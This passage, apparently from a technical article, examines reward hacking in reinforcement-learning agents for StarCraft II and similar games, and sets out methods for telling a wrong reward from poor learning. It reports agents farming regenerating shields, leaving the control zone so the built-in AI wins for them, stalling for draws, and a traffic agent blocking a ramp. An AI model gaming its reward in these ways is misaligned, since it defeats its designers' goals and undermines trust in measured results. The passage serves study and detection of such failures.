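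*JaxMARL* (2023) changes the game rather than the reward in SMAX, its own version of the battles. Protoss units have extra health instead of shields, and Zerg units don't regenerate. This makes damage permanent, so agents can't collect a reward twice for the same damage. It also removes regeneration, which real StarCraft II players have to deal with.

Another option is to reward only kills. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) tests this on SMAX by giving agents a share of the victory reward whenever an enemy dies. It compares this with the standard reward for each bit of damage and with a reward given only when the battle ends. A kill reward would also stop shield farming in the original SMAC, because each enemy can die only once. However, agents get no credit for damage until they kill something, which brings back some of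 the difficulty that the damage reward was meant to solve.

### Repeatable rewards in other games

Dharna and colleagues describe two similar failures outside strategy games. The first is from NetHack, where the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Success is so rare that researchers usually train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

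The second example is from Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, the developer Peter Whidden rewarded an agent for reaching screens that looked different from those it had already seen. The agent left its starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and passing characters kept producing new images. Whidden found the cause by examining the place where the agent was stuck. He got it exploring again just by requiring new screens to differ more from earlier ones.

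In both cases the game kept supplying what the reward counted, as it did with the shields in SMAC and the reappearing targets in CoastRunners. A reward of +10 per kill is harmless if there are five enemies and they stay dead, but it can make it worthwhile to stay and fight forever if new enemies keep arriving.

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to collect a reward repeatedly. In one of the practice tasks that Vinyals and colleagues made for StarCraft II, the agent starts with nine marines against four Roaches. It receives +10 for each Roach killed and −1 for each marine lost, and whenever it clears the map, four new Roaches and five more marines appear. The task is to kill as many Roaches as possible, so collecting the reward repeatedly is not an exploit. The three types of agent averaged between 98 and 101 points, compared with 41 for a human tester and 215 for a top-ranked player.

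### Getting rich instead of winning

StarCraft II has a running score, the Blizzard score, which players see at the end of a match. It adds up a player's unspent resources, completed upgrades, and units and buildings, including those under construction. Vinyals and colleagues used the change in this score at each step as a reward. Mining increases the score, and losing units or buildings reduces it. Spending doesn't change it, because the score counts the new unit in place of the resources spent.

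Since losses lower the score, an agent can't raise it by building something, losing it and building it again. The score's weakness is that it covers only the player's own possessions. Vinyals and colleagues point out that it isn't zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is not the other's loss. Destroying the enemy's base adds nothing to the agent's score, while any soldiers who die in the attack reduce it. Winning also ends the match, so the agent can't keep mining. Vinyals and colleagues say the score correlates with winning and losing only "to some extent".

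The Blizzard score is a potential function Φ that isn't set to zero at the end of the match. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score. Because there is no separate reward for winning, the agent's entire return depends on its score when play stops.

In their full-game experiments, Vinyals and colleagues tried three types of neural network, with 100 runs per method using different settings, and declared a tie after 30 minutes of play. Most agents trained on the Blizzard score ended up leaving their initial workers to mine and built no more units or buildings. Their score improved steadily despite this problem, which could be detected from the match results, since none of the agents won a game, and from the absence of new buildings.

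The Blizzard score was a poor substitute for winning and gave these agents no reason to attack, but their behaviour was also due to poor learning. An agent that exploited the score well would have built more workers to mine more minerals, and soldiers to defend its large economy until time ran out. These agents did much less than that.

The practice task CollectMineralsAndGas supports this reading. The agent has a limited time to gather as many resources as it can, so the reward and the goal are the same. A good player trains more workers early on. Only the best of the networks learned to do so, and even its average of 3,978 was far below the human tester's 6,880. One likely reason is that an inexperienced agent more easily learns to stop giving its workers so many pointless orders, which interrupt mining and reduce the reward immediately. The benefit of training another worker comes later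 and is harder to trace to the decision.

### Rewarding workers for changing jobs

Six students at Chalmers University of Technology had a related problem on the same task (Bennhage, Guldbrand et al., 2019, *Machine Learning in StarCraft II*). They ignored gas and wanted their agent to gather as many minerals as possible. The agent could train a worker, send a worker to mine, build a supply depot (which raises the limit on how many workers a player can have), or do nothing.

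Instead of rewarding minerals directly, the students used the formula

$$R = |F_{i-1} - F_i| \times (0.5 + W_i/50),$$

where F is the number of idle workers, W is the total number of workers and i is the current step. The agent received a reward whenever the number of idle workers changed, in either direction. By the students' description, this happened when a worker started a job, finished one or came into existence. The second factor made each change more valuable when the agent had more workers, to encourage it to train them.

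After 300 rounds of training, the agent collected between 3,000 and 5,000 minerals per round, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for random play. Its best rounds were about as good as those of a simple hand-written program. But in some rounds it stopped at 15 workers, the most it could have without building a depot. The students noticed this when they plotted each round's score, coloured by the final number of workers. Rounds with 34 workers almost always produced more minerals than rounds with fewer. In another training run, the agent sometimes trained no workers beyond the 12 it started with.

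The students were unsure of the cause but suspected either unforeseen effects of the reward or side effects of the actions they had made available. Judging by their formula, the agent seems not to have been exploiting the reward by stopping at 15 workers. Each new worker should earn it two rewards, one for appearing and one for starting to mine, which together come to 2 × (0.5 + W/50), where W is the number of workers after the addition. Going from 12 workers to 15 therefore earns about 4.7, and going from 12 to 34 earns about 42.7. An agent that stopped at 15 lost most of the reward for new workers, as well as minerals.

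The agent's limited observations are a more convincing explanation. The network received only four numbers: the minerals in stock, the idle workers, the unused room for more workers, and whether it had just selected a worker. Once all 15 workers were busy and there was no room for another, the second and third numbers stayed at zero. Bennhage and colleagues suggest that the network's input then stayed almost the same at every step, so it might never receive an input that led it to build a depot. Training was also unstable. When they repeated a run with identical settings, the 15-worker rounds appeared at a different stage of training.

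They also tried two rewards based on minerals. One gave the agent the total at the end of the round, and the other gave it the running total at every step, so minerals gathered early counted again on each later step. Both seemed to do worse than the formula based on idle workers. However, those agents trained for only about 120 rounds and switched more quickly from trying random actions to repeating what had worked, so the comparison is weak evidence of which reward is better.

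The formula contained a loophole, but there is no sign that the agents used it. An agent earns a reward when a worker finishes a depot and becomes idle, and another when it sends the worker back to mine. With 34 workers, the two rewards total about 2.4, however many depots the agent already has. Building each depot uses minerals, which the students wanted the agent to collect. A more capable learner might have discovered the loophole and used its minerals to build depots it didn't need.

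## When the win/loss reward is itself exploited

An agent rewarded only for the result has no reason to farm shields for damage rewards or to hoard minerals. Learning is still difficult, though, and specification gaming is still possible because the win/loss reward is also a proxy. Designers usually want an agent that wins by playing well, but an agent can win, or avoid losing, in other ways.

### Letting the built-in AI fight

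When the SMAC team first trained agents without shaped rewards, the rewards rose and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the play, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the zone in which the training program controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in AI then took control and won battles on their behalf. Jakob Foerster, a co-author of the SMAC paper, describes this in an account published by Dharna and colleagues, and calls the built-in AI "pretty competent".

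Tracking the win rate would not have revealed this. If a team earns +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and wins a share p of its battles, its average return is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The return is therefore the win rate on a different scale, no matter which team members do the fighting.

The exploit may also have been easy to find. Winning a battle takes many coordinated orders, but units that move at random can stray over a boundary. If the built-in AI then won a fair share of the battles, straying would have been one of the first behaviours the reward reinforced. Potential-based shaping would not have removed the incentive to leave the zone, because it preserves the ranking of policies under the win/loss reward.

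The team changed how the program handled the boundary so the built-in AI could no longer take over. The SMAC paper describes a related precaution. In the ordinary game, an idle unit that comes under attack shoots back without orders. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the agents' units with copies that don't shoot back automatically, so the agents had to learn to fight for themselves.

Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke the simulator in this way after the designers had patched the shield exploit. Foerster, however, speaks of "the first experiments" without shaping, in which agents earned nothing for damaging shields. The two accounts are compatible if he means the first experiments without shaping, but his account doesn't show that patching the shield exploit led the agents to break the simulator.

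### Wrong reward or faulty environment?

Dharna and colleagues classify the control-zone exploit as a fault in the environment, meaning the game and the software around it. These agents won, as the designers wanted, but they did so through a gap in the software, whereas the agents that farmed shields collected reward for the wrong thing.

They add that they would have classed the same behaviour as reward hacking if the SMAC team had instead penalised agents whenever the built-in AI took over. This distinction has some basis, because an exploit needs a sequence of play that is possible in the environment and earns a high return. A designer can remove the exploit by making the sequence impossible or by lowering its return, and that choice determines whether the environment or the reward looks faulty afterwards.

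A penalty for leaving the zone works only if it is large enough. Suppose the built-in AI wins 90% of the battles it takes over, so that leaving earns 0.8 on average. With a penalty of 0.5, leaving still earns 0.3, and the agents would earn more by fighting only if they won over 65% of battles themselves. Untrained agents win almost none, so they would still leave. To deter a team that loses every battle, the penalty would have to exceed 1.8. Changing the boundary avoids the need to set a penalty, although the agents may find another gap.

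A hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020), recounted by Dharna and colleagues, needed both kinds of repair. Two teams learned by playing against each other, one rewarded for hiding and the other for finding the hiders. Both pursued the result the researchers had specified, but some of their tactics exploited flaws in the simulation. The playing area at first had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever, until the researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the area. Later the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to force ramps through the outer walls so that the seekers couldn't use them.

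### Playing for a draw

Under the win/loss reward, a policy that wins with probability p and loses with probability l has an expected return of p − l, ignoring discounting. An agent that can always force a draw earns 0, so attacking is better only if the agent would win more often than it loses. A beginner that wins one match in ten and loses the rest averages −0.8, so it earns more by hiding if that forces a draw.

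Vinyals and colleagues saw something close to this in their full-game StarCraft II experiments. Their agents played as Terran, a race whose buildings can fly. None of the agents trained on the win/loss reward learned to win, but the most successful one avoided "constant losses" by lifting its buildings and moving them out of the attackers' range. If it kept them there until the 30-minute limit, it received a reward of 0 instead of −1.

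Flying away was the best policy this agent had found, but not the best possible under this reward, which still ranked a win above a draw. It is hard to improve on, because an agent that starts fighting again will earn less than 0 until it wins as often as it loses. Much of the incentive to draw came from the time limit. By comparison, fewer than 1% of the 800,000 matches between human players that Vinyals and colleagues also collected ended in a tie.

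Discounting gives a losing agent a reason to stall even when no draw is possible, because a sufficiently distant defeat costs almost nothing.

The simplest remedy is to treat running out of time as a loss, as SMAC does. A team with no hope of winning then gains nothing from reaching the time limit, apart from the effect of discounting. But a team that holds out from a nearly lost position also gets no credit for its defence.

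Researchers also count draws differently in reported results. *TStarBots* (2018), which presents two StarCraft II agents, counts a draw as half a win. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), a thesis on the same game, counts a draw as a loss. An agent that drew every match would have a win rate of 50% under the first rule and 0% under the second.

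A harsher penalty for running out of time doesn't guarantee that agents stop stalling. *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) gave five marines a choice between reaching an unguarded beacon and killing a group of enemies that stayed put until provoked. Besides rewards for progress, the agents received +25 for reaching the beacon, +10 for killing the enemies, −10 for being wiped out and −15 for running out of time. Most of the trained agents' failures were still time-outs.

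Discounting weakens that penalty. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Panda and colleagues used, a time-out at step 600 lowers the return, measured from the start, by only 0.04, while a defeat at step 100 lowers it by 3.66. An agent that had not found a way to win would therefore still do better by stalling. But the beacon was unguarded, and walking to it would have earned far more than either outcome, so the stalling is better evidence that the agents learned poorly than that they found a high-reward loophole.

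Capable agents can also draw games they could have won. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent for Stratego, a turn-based board game with hidden pieces. The agent often moved a piece back and forth to threaten a weaker one, and it drew some games against people that it could have won. The researchers restricted these repeated threats. They also changed one of the agent's inputs during play so that the game seemed closer to being declared a draw than it was. This made the agent attack sooner without any change to the reward or the rules.

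### Beating one opponent

A win rate always depends on the opponents. If J(π, o) is the expected win/loss return of policy π against opponent o, training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_o w_o\,J(\pi,o),$$

where the weight w_o is the share of matches against that opponent. Training against a single scripted bot gives that bot a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. The best policy may then rely on a mistake that only this bot makes.

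The win/loss reward is vulnerable when agents play StarCraft II's built-in opponents, which Vinyals and colleagues call "easily exploitable" because their scripts cover a narrow range of strategies. The enemies in SMAC are simpler still. Its designers set the built-in AI to "very difficult", but Michalski and colleagues doubted that the AI had any effect. In three battles, they varied the difficulty while agents acted at random from the same random seed, and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. Removing the AI player also changed nothing. The enemy units were following one order, written into the map file, to march towards a point and attack whatever they met.

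Such an opponent is so predictable that agents can sometimes beat it without observing it. *SMACv2* reports that policies given only the time step and the agent's identity number still won in many SMAC battles. They could memorise a sequence of orders that worked. A high win rate in those battles is therefore weak evidence that agents have learned to respond to an enemy.

A similar problem appeared in a fighting game. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that agents trained against the game's built-in AI could beat it but would not have challenged even low-level competitive players. The built-in AI followed one specific strategy that the agents could exploit and that experienced players don't use.

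Training against more bots helps to a limited extent. LastOrder, a bot for the original StarCraft described in *Macro action selection with deep reinforcement learning in StarCraft* (2018), trained against 28 competition bots and won 83% of 8,000 games against them. In the next year's competition it came 11th of 25. It still won about 75% of its games against most of the newly entered bots, but did badly against two new Terran bots; only four of its 28 training opponents had played Terran. In *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (2018), trained models improved against both familiar bots and two they had not met, but giving a model a memory of earlier observations produced extra gains only against the familiar ones.

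Huang and colleagues' best µRTS agent also trained against a variety of bots and won 91% of its matches. Its hardest opponent was Droplet, which rushes with workers and usually destroyed the agent's first barracks, something other bots rarely did. The agent then kept trying to rebuild until it ran out of resources. This looks more like inexperience than an exploit, but it also happened because the training matches gave too little weight to a kind of opponent that mattered.

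Some newer tests vary the enemy. SMAC-Hard, which *MARPO* (2025) uses to evaluate a training method, switches at random between several enemy scripts. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the battle fixed and changes several aspects of the enemy's behaviour. SMACv2 instead generates new battles, so it mainly tests whether agents can cope with different starting conditions.

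### What self-play changes

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. A trick that exploits one weakness soon stops working, because the copy learns to defend against it. The Smash Bros. agent became far stronger through self-play. After a week, it scored more kills than deaths against several ranked human players, including one ranked 16th. It was still weak against a crude strategy that its old copies had never used.

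*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the known problems. An agent can overfit to its current opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. Fictitious self-play addresses this by training the agent against a mixture of all past strategies, each weighted by how often it has occurred. Many of those opponents are too weak or too strong to teach the agent much, so a prioritised version uses the agent's results against each opponent to favour the more challenging ones. These methods adjust the formula's weights w_o during training.

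Agents trained in this way can improve against opponents they never faced in training. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a StarCraft II agent that first imitated human players and then trained in a league of other learning agents. Its win rate against the built-in bots kept rising although it met none of them in the league, which is better evidence of general skill than a rising win rate against a training partner. But self-play does not fix bugs in the game, and the hide-and-seek teams found some while competing with each other.

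### Margin, speed and casualties

A designer may also care how an agent wins, but the win/loss reward is the same for any winning margin. In Go, the player with more points at the end wins, so programs that maximise the probability of winning, including AlphaGo, give away points late in games they are already winning.

Rewarding the margin of victory instead can lead an agent to win fewer games. Suppose one move guarantees a win by 1 point, while another leads to a 20-point win 60% of the time and a 10-point loss otherwise. The second move has the higher expected margin, 8 points, but loses 40% of games. The two rewards conflict here because the agent is uncertain what will follow its move. Under perfect play on both sides, a player who secures the largest possible margin also wins every game that can be won.

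In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tested this on a small 9×9 board. They modified an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor, to predict and maximise the final score difference. After 1.4 million games of self-play, it played sensibly but lost 14–1 to a strong amateur. It tended not to sacrifice stones for a better result, and in balanced positions it repeatedly played for a larger margin when a narrow win was available, and lost.

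The program ended about 1,500 Elo rating points below SAI, a comparable program trained on wins and losses. By the Elo formula, it would beat SAI about once in 5,600 games. The direction of the gap is consistent with the arithmetic, but this is one training run on a small board, and SAI differs in more than its reward, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other settings.

Speed is harder to separate from the win/loss reward, because discounting already rewards faster wins. At γ = 0.99, a win is worth half as much if it comes 69 steps later. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an agent would prefer an immediate attack that wins 76% of the time and loses otherwise, worth 0.52, to a certain win 69 steps later, worth 0.50. A designer who wants the highest win rate needs a discount factor much closer to 1.

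Casualties affect neither the win/loss reward nor SMAC's default reward. In Michalski and colleagues' replica of SMAC, three Stalkers learned to keep away from five Zealots while shooting at them, but grew careless once few Zealots remained. The researchers suggest this was because dying carried no penalty.

Two Go programs include such preferences while keeping victory the main goal. KataGo maximises a combination of its win rate and a nonlinear function of the score difference. SAI learns from wins and losses alone, but its model of the winning probability includes a number that can be interpreted as the expected margin.

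In a strategy game that rewards a win with +1 and a loss with −1, a designer could add a bonus of up to 0.1 for surviving units, given only after a win. Without draws or discounting, an agent that wins a share p of its matches would average at most 2.1p − 1 per match, while an agent that always wins would average at least 1. If some policy can always win, the best policy under this reward must therefore win at least 95% of its matches.

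## Telling a wrong reward from poor learning

An agent may play badly because it has learned to maximise a reward that doesn't favour winning, or because it has failed to maximise a sound reward. A designer who confuses the two may rewrite a reward that was fine, or improve the learning algorithm and so help the agent exploit a bad reward more effectively.

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) illustrates a simple check with a program that learns to land a helicopter with its engine off. If the program's landings are rougher than a human pilot's, the designer calculates the reward for a landing by each. If the human's landing gets the higher reward, the reward function ranks the two correctly and the learning algorithm has failed to find the better landing. If the human's landing gets the same reward or less, the reward function needs work. The check doesn't require a perfect human landing,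 as long as it is better than the program's.

### Two measures, four cases

Chance can decide a single match, so in a strategy game the designer compares averages:

1. Choose a reference policy, such as a scripted bot, a human player or an earlier version of the agent.
2. Let the trained agent and the reference play many matches against the same opponents, with the same maps, starting positions and time limit.
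3. Calculate each one's win rate and its average return under the proxy reward that the agent trained on.
4. Check whether the two measures put the agent and the reference in the same order.

| Agent's proxy return | Agent's win rate | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the reference's | Lower | The reward misranks the two policies |
| Lower | Lower | The agent has learned badly, and the reward ranks the two correctly |
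| Higher | Higher | No sign of a fault in either |
| Lower | Higher | The reward misranks the two policies, although the agent plays well |

If one policy earns a higher return than another but wins fewer matches, the proxy and the win rate are a hackable pair, as Skalse and colleagues define the term. The CoastRunners boat, which scored highly without finishing the race, is an example. Such a result doesn't prove that the best policy under the reward loses matches. An agent that farms reward might later learn to farm first and then win, which would raise both measures.

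If the agent scores lower than the reference on both measures, there is no evidence yet that the reward is wrong, but a better learner may still find a loophole that earns more than the reference does. Poor learning can also be a reason to change the reward as well as the algorithm. The StarCraft II agents that never won a match under the win/loss reward learned poorly, and a reward that is easier to learn from would have been a reasonable remedy.

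Draws can make even the win/loss reward rank agents differently from the win rate. An agent that wins 40% of its matches and loses the rest averages a reward of −0.2, while a reference that wins 10% and draws the rest averages 0.1. Recording wins, draws and losses separately is safer.

If the agent scores higher on both measures, the reward has passed one comparison. The agent may still be wasting time on farming or winning by exploiting a flaw in the software, as the SMAC agents did when they left their control zone.

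In the remaining case, the agent scores fewer points than the reference but wins more often. This is easy to overlook because the agent is doing what the designer wants. For example, an agent might win with an early worker rush, before it has collected much reward for mining. The proxy gives more reward to the reference's slower, less successful play, and further training may push the agent towards it. The designer should save this version of the agent before training continues.

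In the lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng first checks whether the helicopter flies well in the simulator but not in reality. If so, the simulator is at fault. In a strategy game, the corresponding fault is a difference between training and test matches. Huang and colleagues, for instance, stopped µRTS training matches after 2,000 ticks but allowed 4,000 in their tests. Comparing the agent and the reference first under training conditions keeps such differences out of the diagnosis.

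### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, except for the reward amounts, which come from Huang and colleagues. A trained µRTS agent and a scripted bot each play 100 matches against the same opponents. The event counts are averages per match.

| Event | Agent: count | Agent: reward | Bot: count | Bot: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result (+10, 0 or −10) | 40 wins, 35 draws, 25 losses | 1.5 | 60 wins, 5 draws, 35 losses | 2.5 |
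| Resource harvested (+1) | 30 | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Worker produced (+1) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Building constructed (+0.2) | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Attack order (+1) | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Combat unit produced (+4) | 10 | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| **Total return** | | **117.9** | | **55.7** |

The agent earns more than twice the bot's return but wins 20 percentage points fewer matches, so the reward misranks them. Of the 62.2-point gap in return, combat units account for 24 points, attack orders for 20 and harvesting for 18. The match-result component favours the bot by only one point. Winning every match, with nothing else changed, would raise the agent's return by only 8.5 points.

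These totals leave out discounting. The designer should repeat the calculation with the discount factor used in training, since discounting can change which policy has the higher total when one earns its rewards much earlier than the other.

The next question is whether 100 matches are enough. If the two policies win shares p₁ and p₂ of n matches each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

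The standard error here is about 0.07, or 7 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the bot's true advantage is probably between 6 and 34 points. After 30 matches each, the same win rates would give an interval from about −5 to 45 points, so the agent might be the better player.

Detecting a smaller difference in win rate takes far more matches. The table shows how many matches each policy must play for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference at the 5% significance level, when the two win rates lie on either side of 50%.

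| True difference in win rate | Matches per policy |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 95 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |

Huang and colleagues played 100 games against each of 13 bots. The margin of error in the win rate is therefore about plus or minus 10 percentage points for a single bot that the agent beats half the time, and about 3 points for the whole pool. Comparing returns often takes fewer matches. If the return in the example varied from match to match with a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of the difference would be 4.2, far smaller than the gap of 62.

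These figures assume the matches are independent. In a deterministic game, two scripted bots that use no random numbers play the same match every time, so 100 repeats give the designer no more information than one. Varying the maps and starting positions helps by producing different matches.

Playing more matches also can't make up for having only one training run. Huang and colleagues trained four agents in each setting, with different random seeds, and used the win/loss reward to choose which one to test further. This is a sensible way to find a strong player, but a designer diagnosing a reward should examine all four, because choosing by wins would discard the most informative agent, one with a high shaped return and few wins.

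### A reference that is too weak, or too good at everything

Comparing the agent with a weak player can hide a wrong reward. Suppose the scripted bot had won only 20% of its matches and the agent 25%, with a much higher return. Nothing would look wrong, because the agent would be ahead on both measures. Comparing the same agent with a player who won 90% of matches with a modest return would reveal the problem, since the agent would have the higher return but far fewer wins.

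A strong reference player can also hide a wrong reward. An expert who mines more, builds more and wins more than the agent will beat it on both reward and win rate, which suggests poor learning even if the agent spends every match farming reward. A player who wins quickly with few units is a better test, because that player gives up most of the intermediate rewards. It therefore helps to compare the agent with several players who differ in style as well as strength. Designers can also rank example games in these styles by reward before training.

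### Recording both measures during training

Huang and colleagues trained on the shaped reward but also recorded the win/loss reward for each match. Plotting the two together lets a designer see when they diverge. If the agent trains by self-play, the designer has to measure its win rate in separate matches against fixed opponents, because an agent playing a copy of itself wins about half the time however good it becomes.

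If the return rises while the win rate falls, the reward is probably leading the agent away from winning. A rising return with a flat win rate is ambiguous, especially early on, when the agent may be learning to mine and build before it can fight. A wrong reward becomes more likely if the return keeps rising long after the agent has mastered those skills, or if it rises mainly because matches last longer. A falling return with a rising win rate can mean the agent is improving, since an agent that wins sooner has less time to collect other rewards. Recording match length helps to separate these explanations.

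Researchers can use saved copies of the agent to find when a problem began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests such a procedure on language models. A monitoring model reads three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced points in training. The estimated start of the hacking is the earliest point where it finds suspicious behaviour that later examples support. The same schedule in a strategy game would require watching 48 replays.

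### How the gap grows with ability

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the most systematic experiments on this question in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards and measured the true reward separately. The agents controlled cars in a traffic simulator, set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, flew a plane in the Atari shooting game Riverraid, and gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. None of these four environments is a strategy game.

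The proxies were wrong in three ways. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, others measured the wrong concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and whether their behaviour changed suddenly.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell | Sudden change |
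|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed for commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Area | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
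| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk for cost of treatment | Concept | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues varied ability mainly by changing the size of the neural networks, whose parameter counts differed by factors of 100 to 10,000. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway and was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway could drive faster, but the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

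This was one of four sudden changes that Pan and colleagues call phase transitions. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have found the proxy useful and had little warning that it would fail with larger ones. The same could happen in a strategy game if weak agents win by dealing damage, but a stronger one learns to let enemy shields regrow so it can damage them again. A reward that has passed the two-measure comparison therefore needs another test whenever the agent improves substantially.

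Other ways of making agents more capable had similar effects. When traffic agents could control acceleration more finely, their proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell, so a designer can't rely on a suspicious rise in return as a warning. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. That proxy was one of the four that did no harm when the networks grew, so the count of five harmful proxies out of nine depends on how one makes the agents more capable.

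Whether a reward is wrong also depends on what counts as the true goal. The larger insulin-dosing networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive. This is a failure only for a patient who cares most about cost. Strategy games have a clearer goal, but some of the same ambiguity remains when the designer wants the agent to win by ordinary play.

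Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were unrelated to the true rewards by calculating their correlation over 30 trajectories, for agents early in training and for those with the highest proxy return. The correlation was negative only for the merging task with average speed as its reward, and hacking also occurred with proxies that had a clearly positive correlation. Likewise, even if an agent in a strategy game deals more damage in the matches it wins, rewarding more damage may not produce more wins.

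### Detecting bad policies without the true reward

In traffic or public health, the true reward may be hard to observe. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector receives a trusted policy, which people have judged acceptable, and must classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic without seeing its true reward. The benchmark contains 74 policies from five of the traffic and epidemic tasks, and one of the researchers labelled 38 of them problematic.

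Their simple detectors run the unknown policy and compare its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would have used in the same states. Two detectors average the difference over the run, one using the Jensen-Shannon distance and the other the Hellinger distance, both standard measures of how much probability distributions differ. Another uses the range of the Hellinger distance. The table gives the chance that each detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which would be 50% for guessing.

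| Task | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, too small an area | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, wrong concept | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong concept | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task. The samples are also small. The first task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, so there are only 21 pairs to compare, and each pair moves the result by almost 5 points.

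Strategy-game designers have less need of such a detector because they can usually count wins. It could still help when the win rate is misleading, as in the control-zone case. But distance from a trusted policy is a sign of unfamiliar play, which may be an exploit or a better strategy, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, which would also have looked suspicious.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) returns to the traffic, epidemic and insulin environments with proxies that all correlated with the true reward under a reasonable starting policy. Training on them still produced reward hacking. Penalizing the agent for visiting states more or less often than the starting policy did prevented this better than penalizing it for choosing different actions. For example, a strategy-game agent could give nearly the same orders as a good player but retreat whenever victory was near. Its actions would differ on only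 a few steps, but the states it visited would increasingly differ from those of a player who finished the match.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. Agents hacked the reward more or less often depending on how frequently they received it and how well it matched the true goal. The paper's countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests, but the researchers expected a smaller reduction in practice, partly because of false alarms.

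*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known loopholes in text games for language models, so that a program can check with certainty whether a model used one. A strategy-game researcher could do the same, for example by adding a building that sells for more than it costs. The researcher could then test whether a detector finds this exploit, though a detector that finds planted loopholes might still miss unexpected ones.

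### Examining how the agent plays

Event counts can make a vague suspicion specific. In SMAC, any damage beyond the enemies' starting health and shields must have gone to health or shields that had regenerated. In µRTS, a designer could compare the number of attack orders with the number that hit their target, or the number of combat units produced with the number that ever left the base.

Time to victory helps expose an agent that wins but delays. A better measure than total match length is how long the agent takes to end the match after gaining an overwhelming advantage, compared with how long the reference takes from the same position. A match may be long overall because the opponent defended well.

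These counts detect only what the designer has thought to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of reward hacking in language models, similarly argues that monitoring specific features of a model's output helps with known weaknesses, but that chasing exploits one by one is unsustainable. Replays can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to count, such as units leaving the zone where the training program controls them. The sample should include victories, defeats, draws, unusually long matches and those with the highest return, because watching only victories or only defeats would miss some behaviour.

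### Finding the reward behind a decision

The worked example split up the reward that an agent had already collected. Reward decomposition can also split its predictions. Let Q(s,a) be the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The agent learns a separate prediction Q_c for each type of reward c, and these add up to the total:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

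For example, the SMAC team facing five Zealots with 10 health points each could kill them immediately or let their shields regrow first. If regrowth takes 30 steps and earns nothing itself, and the team is certain to win either way, accurate predictions would be:

| Type of reward | Kill now | Wait, then kill | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 50 | 221.9 | +171.9 |
| Kills | 50 | 37.0 | −13.0 |
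| Victory | 200 | 147.9 | −52.1 |
| **Total** | **300** | **406.8** | **+106.8** |

The damage reward alone makes waiting worthwhile. A single total for each action would show which one the agent prefers but not the reason.

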